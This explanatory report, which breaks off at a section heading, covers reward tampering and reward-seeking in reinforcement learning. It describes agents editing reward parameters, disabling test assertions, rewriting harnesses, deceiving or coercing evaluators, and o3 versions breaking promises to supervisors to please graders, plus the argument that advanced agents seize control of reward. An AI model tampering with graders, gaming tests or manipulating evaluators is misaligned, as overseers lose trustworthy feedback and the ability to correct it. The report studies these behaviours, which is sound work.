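# How a reinforcement-learning agent can tamper with its evaluator, its training data and its reward predictor

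## What is the agent meant to change, and what else can its actions reach?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. It is used to train programs that play Go and Atari games, and AI companies use it to shape how chatbots answer. The reward is a stand-in for what the designers want done. An agent can sometimes increase its reward without doing the job, by interfering with whatever produces the reward, such as a sensor, a piece of software or a person who gives ratings. Researchers call this reward tampering. The problem is awkward because the abilities that let an agent do useful work also let it interfere with how that work is evaluated.

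### States, actions, rewards and policies

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature of the room. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, for instance "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". The thermostat starts with a more or less random policy, and the room swings between hot and cold. Over many attempts the training procedure strengthens whatever led to more reward, and a sensible rule emerges. In symbols, training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

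$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

That sum doesn't include the comfort of the people in the room. This hardly matters for an ordinary thermostat, which can raise its reading only by warming the room. But a thermostat with a robot arm could also raise it by holding a cup of warm tea against its own thermometer.

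Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that such tricks are impossible. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call this the secure feedback assumption: the reward the agent observes always equals the true reward, because no action can affect the channel that carries it. The assumption is mostly reasonable for a simulated game, but outside a simulator, the sensor, the computer and the person giving the ratings are all in the same world as the agent, so its actions may affect them. Their example is a software assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant could get the user addicted to games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and therefore to satisfy. It would then collect higher ratings for a service the user would never have asked for. Kumar and colleagues expected feedback that the agent can influence to become normal in important applications,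 especially where the task needs human feedback.

### Learning the reward from people

People are involved mostly because nobody knows how to write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is unclear which function of camera pixels amounts to "scrambled". Designers can write a rough approximation, but an agent will often maximise the approximation without doing what they want.

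People are much better at recognising a good result than at defining one. OpenAI's general-audience article *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how an evaluator taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by judging which of two clips was better about 900 times, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time. The researchers then spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. But an evaluator who could not have done the task may also struggle to notice when the agent has only appeared to do it.

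The training method of Christiano and colleagues has three processes running side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that a second neural network, the reward predictor, assigns to its behaviour.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to the evaluator, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare them.
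3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward predictor until its scores agree as well as possible with the evaluator's stored choices, which are the feedback data.

The third step needs a link between scores and choices. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip and call the totals $R_1$ and $R_2$. The method assumes that

$$P(\text{evaluator picks clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the two clips have equal totals, the formula gives the evaluator even odds of picking either one. If clip 1 leads by two points, the evaluator should pick it about 88 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, but this covers only carelessness. If the agent has systematically misled the evaluator, the formula still treats the choices as reliable evidence of what the evaluator prefers. The damage also spreads to behavior no evaluator judged,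 because evaluators gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its surroundings and the predictor scored the rest by extrapolation.

Developers of language models use the same loop, with some changes of name and scale. They call the reward predictor a "reward model" and count a whole reply to a prompt as one action. In the standard arrangement, as Lambert describes it, the prompts come from a fixed dataset and the reply does not affect which prompt comes next. Such an agent can affect little beyond whoever or whatever reads the reply, whereas a model that runs code and edits files over many steps can affect far more. Developers now also train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for example the result of a maths problem. This part of training has no human evaluator, but an agent with file access might edit the checking program.

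### The causal graph

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter drew this loop as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that a change in the first can change the second.

The agent's action changes the state, which here means every aspect of the world that has no node of its own in the diagram. The state affects what the evaluator observes. The evaluator uses these observations and their own preferences to produce feedback data, which trains the reward predictor. The state also affects what the agent observes, through a camera for instance, and the predictor computes the reward from those observations. The state therefore influences the reward through both the feedback that determines how the predictor assigns reward and the observations that provide its evidence of what happened.

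In Everitt and Hutter's diagram, a green arrow from the agent's action to the state marks the influence the designers intend. If the agent tidies the table, for example, the reward should follow. Five red arrows run from the action to the evaluator, the evaluator's observation, the feedback data, the agent's observation and the reward predictor. The discussion of examples adds a sixth target, the reward signal itself, since an agent might bypass a working predictor and set the reward directly to its maximum. No arrow runs from the action to the evaluator's underlying preferences, so the standard for a good outcome stays the same even if the agent changes the person who judges.

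An arrow marks something that can happen, and working out whether an agent would have reason to make it happen takes a separate analysis of incentives. Everitt and Hutter admitted that most of their examples had not occurred, but claimed that any one shortcut would almost completely separate the agent's goal from its designer's, so that no red arrow is much less serious than another. This seems right for an agent that fully exploits its shortcut. Weaker agents will do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether they have found a way to black out a camera or to frighten their owner.

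The graph makes more sense next to two simpler arrangements that the same work analyses.

With a *programmed reward*, the designers write a reward function before launch and don't change it afterwards. The red arrows point to the reward function, the reward signal and the observations that the function reads. Because there is no evaluator while the agent runs, the agent can't deceive one, but there is also no evaluator to notice if something goes wrong.

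With a *reward button*, a person watches the agent and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. The arrow to the reward function disappears because there is no longer a reward function, and the arrow to the agent's observation disappears because the reward no longer depends on the agent's sensors. The arrow to the reward signal stays, and new arrows point to the evaluator and to what the evaluator sees. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it with a fingerprint-locked remote control that sends an encrypted signal. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one each time it gets less than the maximum reward. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the robot is coercing the owner rather than altering the signal.

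*Interactively learned reward*, the loop of evaluator, data and predictor, has the red arrows of both simpler arrangements, with the predictor replacing the programmed function, plus an arrow to the feedback data that neither has. Although this arrangement has the most weak points, the argument for it is that a person who keeps sending feedback can correct the predictor when the agent's sensors mislead it. That is impossible with a programmed function once it has shipped. The agent can also consult the predictor about a plan before carrying it out, and some of the proposed training designs depend on this. Correction works only if the predictor keeps learning. Leike and colleagues note that when researchers froze a reward model and kept training an agent against it, the agent learned to exploit the model's mistakes, and no new feedback arrived to fix them.

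*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* supersedes the 2018 work. Its 2021 version (Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, 2021) sorts the problems into two groups. The first is tampering with the reward function, which includes its code, its output and the feedback that trains it. The second is tampering with the function's input, which is the information it receives about the world.

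They also distinguished the observed reward, which the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if the reward function were the one the designers meant. Suppose the designers want diamonds brought to a goal area and rocks kept out, so they set the reward to +1 per diamond and −1 per rock. The agent can reach the setting for rocks and flips it to +1. If it then delivers one diamond and two rocks, the observed reward is 3 and the intended reward is −1.

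The newer grouping is tidier, but it no longer separates the evaluator from what the evaluator observes. Everitt and Hutter had partly done this in 2018, when they classed tampering with either one as "data corruption" on the ground that bad data is the only problem it causes. That is correct as far as the reward predictor is concerned. But drugging or threatening a human evaluator also harms that person, which is a good reason to keep the longer list.

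### Tampering and gaming

Everitt and Hutter asked whether each component in their graphs could be wrong or misleading as it stands, and whether the agent's actions could modify it. Leike and colleagues named this distinction, calling it reward gaming when an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function and reward tampering when it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means using a loophole to get more reward than the designers intended.

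Two video games show the difference between gaming a reward and tampering with it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to go round in a small circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than racing. This was gaming, because the scoring rule worked as written. Super Mario World has a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. An agent could in theory use this bug to write itself a new score, which would be tampering.

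Gaming and tampering need different remedies. A more accurate predictor should in principle prevent gaming, but accuracy doesn't protect against an agent that can replace the predictor or corrupt what trains it. Against tampering, Leike and colleagues suggested strengthening the integrity of the hardware, the software and the feedback. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes much the same division for language models, with better-specified rewards as the remedy for gaming and an architecture in which the agent cannot come to control its reward signal as the remedy for tampering. "Wireheading" is an older name for tampering, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. The terms are still used loosely. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for the exploitation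 of badly specified objectives, and "wireheading" and "reward tampering" only for direct manipulation of the reward channel.

The boundary between gaming and tampering is not perfectly sharp. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver and use it to appear to be at the destination. Everitt and Hutter listed this in 2018 as an error in the observation function, which makes it gaming, but the 2021 paper lists the same example as input tampering. That paper also first says that tampering excludes gaming, then later describes input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming".

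An agent that hangs a picture in front of a camera has not altered the camera, which still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that an agent tampers when it pushes the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world outside the range the designers intended. Under this definition, blocking the camera with a picture is tampering, but turning the camera is not. The definition works provided the designers can say what range they intended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead divides reward hacking into cases that come from flawed reward signals and cases that come from environments with too few constraints. It finds that boundary fuzzy too, because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task.

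A simpler test is enough for most cases. The agent has tampered with a component if the component itself has changed, and has gamed it if the component is unchanged but was simply wrong. By this test, the GPS car is gaming.

The table applies the test to all six components. Its hypothetical cases come from Everitt and Hutter.

| Component | Tampering: the agent alters it | Gaming: the agent exploits an error in it | Why the designers would object |
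|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | An agent supplies its supervisor with a drug that makes people approve of anything (hypothetical) | A chatbot endorses a user's grandiose claims, because raters tend to reward agreement (real; Lambert) | Approval stops tracking what the person wanted, and the person may come to harm |
| Evaluator's observation | An agent hacks its supervisor's news feed and slips in stories about its good works (hypothetical) | A robot hand hovers between the camera and an object, and seems to be holding it (real; OpenAI) | The evaluator gives an honest verdict on something that did not happen |
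| Feedback data | A program that runs a city submits votes for its own decisions through the citizens' web form (hypothetical) | A robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks a leading question, and gets the answer "paper clips" (hypothetical) | The predictor learns preferences that nobody holds, and applies them to later behaviour |
| Agent's observation | A surveillance system that earns reward for low crime short-circuits its cameras (hypothetical) | A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt points its sensors at a clean patch of floor (hypothetical) | The predictor scores a world that does not exist |
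| Reward predictor | An agent installs its own "update", which always gives the maximum (hypothetical) | A language model writes long, confident answers that score well and help no more than short ones (real; Lambert) | Every later reward may be wrong, even if the data and the sensors are sound |
| Reward signal | A robot with a reward button on its head bangs its head against a wall (hypothetical) | None of its own: a misleading number normally comes from a faulty predictor | The number has lost all connection with the task |

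The real cases are all in the gaming column, partly because the list is old. In 2018 Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and doubted that it would be a practical problem for teams that followed good software design. Agents that write and run software have since produced less contrived examples. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which agents cheated inside their test environments by disabling assertions (checks that stop a program when a result is wrong), leaking the correct labels or falsifying intermediate measurements. Disabling a check alters part of the reward process, so it belongs in the tampering column. The paper examines agents that rewrite their own harness, the software through which a model receives its tasks and uses its tools. These agents keep their modifications between rounds,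 so a check disabled once can stay disabled in every later version.

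## Why would an agent take an unintended route to reward?

The red arrows mark what an agent's actions can affect. Everitt and colleagues use the idea of an instrumental goal to work out whether the agent gains anything from affecting those things. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. For example, a delivery robot has an instrumental goal to charge its battery. It has no instrumental goal to bring good weather, because it can't control the weather, even though good weather would help. It also has none to scuff the pavement, because although it can do so, that wouldn't raise its observed reward.

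### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows mean the same as in the earlier graph. Dotted arrows into a square show the only information the agent can use to make that decision.

Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, meaning that you can start at a square in the diagram, follow the arrows forwards through X and arrive at a diamond. The position of the robot's parcel meets this condition, because the robot moves the parcel and the reward depends on where it ends up. The weather doesn't meet it because no path leads there from a decision, and neither does the pavement, since no path connects it to the reward.

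If something can affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to make it more informative for those decisions. Suppose a delivery robot steers by a camera, and a sensor at the customer's door determines its reward. The robot may have a reason to wipe a fogged lens, but it has no reason to falsify the picture, because a false picture would only make it steer badly. If the reward is instead computed from the camera picture, the lens can also affect the reward without going through the robot's decisions, so a false picture might increase the reward.

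In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the test to human feedback. People must observe the agent's behaviour to judge it, so the behaviour can affect them, and their feedback determines the reward. Their preferences therefore lie on a path from behaviour to reward, and the agent may have an incentive to manipulate those preferences. Ward and colleagues give the example of a feed that makes its users more emotional because emotional users press "like" more often. They argue that the incentive exists even if the agent and the person interact only once, though longer interactions strengthen it.

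The test's result depends on which arrows the graph includes. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 graph has no arrow from the agent's action to the evaluator's underlying preferences, so the test finds no incentive to change them. Ward and colleagues model a person whose preferences can shift, and the test then finds that incentive. Choosing between the two graphs requires deciding what "preferences" refers to and whether the system can change them, and neither question can be answered from the graphs.

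If there is no path, the agent has no instrumental goal, however intelligent it becomes, provided the missing arrows really are missing. But a path doesn't guarantee such a goal, because an arrow from X to Y means only that Y can depend on X, not that it does. Everitt and colleagues mention a simple exception, a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every situation. The agent can still alter that function, so the diagram stays the same, but the agent would gain nothing by altering it. They therefore claim only that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper.

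### Rocks and diamonds

To find out whether tampering pays in a particular case, one has to put in numbers. Everitt and colleagues do this by placing the diamonds and rocks of the earlier example on a small grid, where the agent pushes them towards the goal area. At each time step the agent observes the reward

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\, D_t + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\, K_t$$

where $D_t$ and $K_t$ are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area. The two parameters, written with the Greek letter theta, set what each object is worth, and each is either +1 or −1. Both parameters have a tile on the grid. When the agent stands on a tile, that parameter flips.

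There is also a user on the grid. The parameters start out wrong, so that the agent earns reward for rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects them to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. With one diamond and two rocks to deliver, the agent has three main options:

| What the agent does | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Best delivery | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
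|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user | −1 | +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Walks around the user and flips the diamond parameter | +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent maximises observed reward. Given enough time to make the detour worthwhile, it first sets both parameters to +1. It still delivers the diamond as intended, but it also collects the rocks, because every object now earns +1. Everitt and colleagues also describe agents with redesigned objectives that behave differently on this grid, which this report covers later with the training designs.

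The standard agent behaves this way in experiments as well as in calculations. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained agents on an earlier version of the grid, borrowed from the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the agent can push around the words that state the rules. The rules at first rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent quickly discovered that it could push the reward word so that the rules rewarded rocks, and then collect those. It received more reward than a redesigned agent that left the word where it was, but collected far fewer diamonds.

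### Who decides what counts as the reward process?

In the table's middle row, the agent avoids someone who would have corrected its reward, without altering anything. A test for altered components would miss this, but Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering because they define tampering by what the designers were relying on.

Designers assume, often without writing it down, that certain conditions will hold while the agent runs, and that under those conditions the reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. Everitt and colleagues call these the intended conditions. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. On the grid, the intended conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the parameter tiles. The agent can raise its observed reward by breaking either one.

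Like the definition of input tampering, this one works only if the designers can say what they intended. If they never considered that the agent might schedule its work for when the supervisor is asleep, their list of conditions won't cover it.

Everitt and colleagues point out that tampering can't be determined from the usual description of a reinforcement-learning environment, a Markov decision process, so that description can't replace such lists. A Markov decision process lists the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward in each state. The setting of a parameter is just another fact about the state, like the position of the diamond. Stepping on a tile that changes the setting therefore looks the same as a good move, because it leads to a state in which deliveries earn more reward.

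The same grid could represent a factory floor, where stepping on the tile doesn't change the reward function but starts a machine that turns worthless rocks into something the customer values as much as diamonds. The states, moves and rewards could all be identical to those of the original grid, but stepping on the tile would now be an excellent way for the agent to do its job.

Outside a gridworld, too, a cleaning robot can affect the floor, or the memory chip that stores its reward, only by physical means. Somebody therefore has to label the parts that count as the reward process. A learning algorithm that receives only states and rewards doesn't receive those labels, so it can't learn that one way of increasing the reward was intended and the other was cheating.

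### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) start from missing labels of this kind and try to show that an agent not only may take an unintended route to reward but probably will.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box whose screen shows a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the screen and passes the number to an agent as its reward. The agent has to work out from experience what its reward depends on. It could hypothesize that the reward equals the number on the box, or that it equals the number the camera sees. During ordinary operation the two numbers are always the same, so the agent can't tell from past experience which hypothesis is right.

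The agent could test whether its reward depends on the number in front of the camera by putting a piece of paper with a "1" on it there. If its reward jumps to 1, the hypothesis is right. From then on, a planner that maximizes future reward will try to keep a "1" in front of the camera and stop anybody from taking it away.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne state the assumptions they need:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
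2. When it is uncertain, it plans rationally and weighs what an experiment would teach it against what the experiment costs.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers favour.
4. The experiment that separates the hypotheses is cheap, whichever of them is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it.
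6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The last two assumptions are needed to conclude that tampering would be catastrophic rather than a nuisance. However secure the agent's reward already is, a little more energy or a few more defences would make it slightly more secure, so the agent would keep acquiring resources that people need to live.

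The part about ambiguity is hard to fault. If two explanations have agreed on every observation so far, those observations are not evidence for one over the other. The third assumption is more open to dispute, since nobody knows what biases a trained neural network has about such things, and developers could try to instil a helpful one. Besides the numbered assumptions, the set-up presumes that the agent learns what produces reward and then plans, over a long period, to get more of it. Some theoretical agents work this way by definition. Whether the systems that companies train do so depends on what training produces.

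### Turner's objection

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, argued that training usually produces something else. His target was the habit of assuming that an agent trained with reward must want reward. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that developers commonly use to train language models with reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, such an algorithm changes a network after each action by

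$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here lower-case $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $R$ for the reward received and $b$ for a baseline such as the average reward. The remaining factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. The action becomes more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

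The reward is a multiplier in this formula that sets how far the weights move. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it at all. Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's thinking as a chisel shapes a statue, and that this gives us no reason to expect the trained agent to aim at reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. While doing this, the robot is processing facts about trash and bins, so the training strengthens responses such as "grab the trash in front of you". If the robot became clever enough to understand the button, it could press it itself, but nothing in its history has strengthened button-pressing, and its existing motives concern trash. Knowing that a press would alter its weights gives it no reason to want that change. Similarly, many people avoid addictive drugs because they know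 what the drugs would do to their motivation.

Trained agents can learn goals that are neither what their designers intended nor reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right of the level instead. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used over 100 training sequences and over 250 environments unlike those used in training, and found that salient features drive how agents' goals carry over to new environments. This fits Turner's general picture, but it also suggests that an agent might well form a goal around the reward process if that process became a salient feature of training.

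### Selected behaviour and planned behaviour

Turner's objection does not rule out tampering, because an agent can tamper without wanting reward. The standard agent on the Baba Is You grid learned by trial and error. On a small board it was bound to bump into the reward word eventually. When it did, it received more reward, and training strengthened the moves that had led there. This process does not require the agent to know what a reward function is.

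An idealised model of training makes the point more precise. Suppose a share $p$ of the agent's attempts show some trait, such as pushing the word, and that attempts with the trait earn $r_1$ on average while attempts without it earn $r_0$. In the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing strategies in a population, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

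If the trait never occurs, $p$ is zero and stays at zero, however much reward the trait would have earned. This part of the mathematics supports Turner, since a robot that never presses the button never learns to press it. If the trait occurs in 1% of attempts and earns more reward, it spreads, slowly at first and about 25 times faster once it reaches half of them. The equation has no term for motive, so a blind habit that happens to fool the grader (whatever scores the agent's work) grows at the same rate as a deliberate plan to fool it, if the two are equally common and earn the same reward.

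A rule against cheating doesn't necessarily stop this process. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written set of rules, including one never to game an evaluation. They then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The same coding training raised the cheating rate of the original model, which hadn't been taught the rules, from 3% to 38% on one set of unsolvable programming tasks. The models that had learned the rule still learned to cheat on such tasks.

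The same act of tampering can come about in two ways. Training may have selected the behaviour because it earned reward in the past, or the agent may have worked out that it would earn reward now. The difference matters to a designer because a selected habit should have left traces in the training records and should appear mostly in situations that resemble training, whereas an agent that plans can attempt a route that no agent has ever tried. Such an agent can also behave exactly as intended until a route becomes available.

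Adaptation to feedback and planning are detected by different experiments. To work out which part of a trained system counts as making the decision, Ward and colleagues ask whether the system would come out different if people gave different feedback and it were trained again. If so, it has adapted to the feedback. Even the trash robot passes this test. To detect planning, an experimenter has to keep the training rewards the same, change only what the agent *believes* will earn reward, and see whether it acts on the new belief.

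### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking in language models. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In their experiments, the grader is the automated process that scores the model's work during training.

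Højmark and colleagues gave models beliefs about what the grader and other parties prefer by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that all describe a world in which the belief is true. Each world took about 4,600 documents. The documents describe the parties' preferences but avoid showing AI models acting on them, since a model could copy the behavior it had read about. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models can recognize this as a test. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and submitted code in the style the user preferred.

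Many of the preferences concern trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They are useful because nobody has much reason to care about them.

Early attempts to tell whether a model was seeking reward failed because its behavior could be explained in other ways. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotes and starts using them may be seeking reward, or it may have concluded that users probably like them too. Models drew such inferences quite freely. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and decided that the leadership must support the law.

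The final design removes the ambiguity by setting two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and that another party, say the users, prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues then compare how often each copy uses $f$:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{other party prefers } f)$$

A positive gap means the model's behaviour favours the grader. Most gaps are reported in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the behaviour, because a behaviour that already occurs 95% of the time can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

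Before using the method on a model with unknown aims, the researchers tested it on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please, including the two not trained to please the grader.

### What happened to o3

Højmark and colleagues mainly studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They compared versions saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the tendency to side with one over the other stayed flat or changed comparatively little. So the later versions had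 not simply become more responsive to any documents they read.

The most striking results come from a higher-stakes task, in which the model can finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. One copy of the model has learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy has learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
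|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. Whether the late version keeps its promise depends largely on what it thinks the grader wants, even when the leadership wants the opposite.

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. With the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more prominent in the model's thinking, regardless of who the documents said favoured it.

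They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. Learning one way to extract reward seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

Some transcripts explicitly describe what the model is doing. In one, which the researchers admit they picked for effect, a user asks for an odd number, but a block of data reveals that the grader rewards even ones. The late version of o3 deliberately gives an even number. But on evaluations designed to bring out such reasoning, the early and late versions mentioned the grader about equally often, in 30 to 32% of transcripts, so someone who read only the transcripts might have concluded that little had changed between the versions.

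Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's research on the internal activity of Claude Fable 5. The model represented environments that were easier to cheat in differently from those that were harder, and this difference grew during training. When researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is hard to reconcile with a model that earns reward by habit and has no working representation of the grader.

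One reason for caution is that documents about a grader inevitably differ from documents about a company's leadership, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an unnoticed difference may favour one side. The upward trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others. The tasks mostly involve code, where developers apply heavy reinforcement learning and visible tests are a constant reminder of grading. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the 87% figure does not describe any product that people used.

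In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence about whether the o3 result is correct. But it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable answers will turn a model into a reward-seeker.

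### Why more training might favour reward-seeking

If o3 acquired the tendency and Olmo 3 did not, something about the training or the model must explain the difference. One possible explanation is variety. The blog post *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model, examining when training should favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning.

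If a training run rewards 1,000 attempts in one environment, a trick that works only there can be strengthened up to 1,000 times. If the same 1,000 attempts are spread over 100 environments, each local trick is strengthened about ten times. But the habit of working out what the grader will check may be useful in all 100 environments, so it can still be strengthened up to 1,000 times. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate at the end if the training is diverse enough. When initial probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where reward-seeking dominates and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line. Each tenfold cut in the initial probability can therefore be offset by multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

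One commenter on the post *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic also transfers between environments, and arithmetic is not reward-seeking. Diverse training therefore favours general strategies of every kind, including the careful reasoning that developers want. The toy model explains how reward-seeking could prevail over many environment-specific tricks, but it is less informative about whether reward-seeking would prevail over an equally general habit of working out what the user wants.

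Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives this sort of reasoning a firmer, quantitative basis. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, with computing power held constant, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. That agrees with Højmark and colleagues' explanation of o3, that tracking the grader scores well in almost any environment. Since AI companies keep adding training environments, both pieces of work suggest that future models will seek reward more unless developers counteract it.

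Such models may not care about reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour equally. For instance, a model might please its grader to avoid being modified. Redwood Research also considers it far from certain that models will develop any of these motives, partly because of inoculation prompting. Developers using this technique tell the model during training that an exploit is acceptable in this setting, so that using the exploit doesn't teach it to defy instructions.

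### What each side can still maintain

Turner's account of the mechanism is consistent with the o3 results and helps explain them. His trash robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model has read about graders, hidden tests and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, and it reasons in words before it acts. If a thought about what the grader will check precedes a successful answer, the policy-gradient update strengthens that thought like any other, so training can instill an interest in reward in a model that already has the concept.

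Turner can also maintain that such an interest is not inevitable, and Olmo 3 and the coin-collecting agent support this. He can add that nobody has shown that o3 values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' measure deliberately doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end from one that seeks it as a means. But any reassurance people drew from his argument has become hard to defend, because at least one frontier model, partway through its training, acted on its beliefs about reward against its developers' wishes.

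One premise of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument looked like an artefact of theory but now has some experimental support. A trained model can represent the process that rewards it and choose its actions accordingly. Their conclusion requires more than this. The o3 versions produced what they expected the grader to reward, and in the promise-keeping task they did not alter the grader itself. Writing code in the style a grader scores highly falls far short of planning, over months or years, to take control of the grader and keep everyone else away from it. Models have edited tests and grading programs in other cases, discussed later with the reward predictor, but those too involved short tasks and limited aims.

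The two kinds of reward-seeker would behave differently once a grader lost its power over them. A model that wanted approval for its own sake might keep looking for something to please, or try to seize whatever still issued the reward, while one that had been pleasing the grader to protect some other goal would have no reason to keep doing so.

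## How can an agent win approval by shaping what the evaluator sees?

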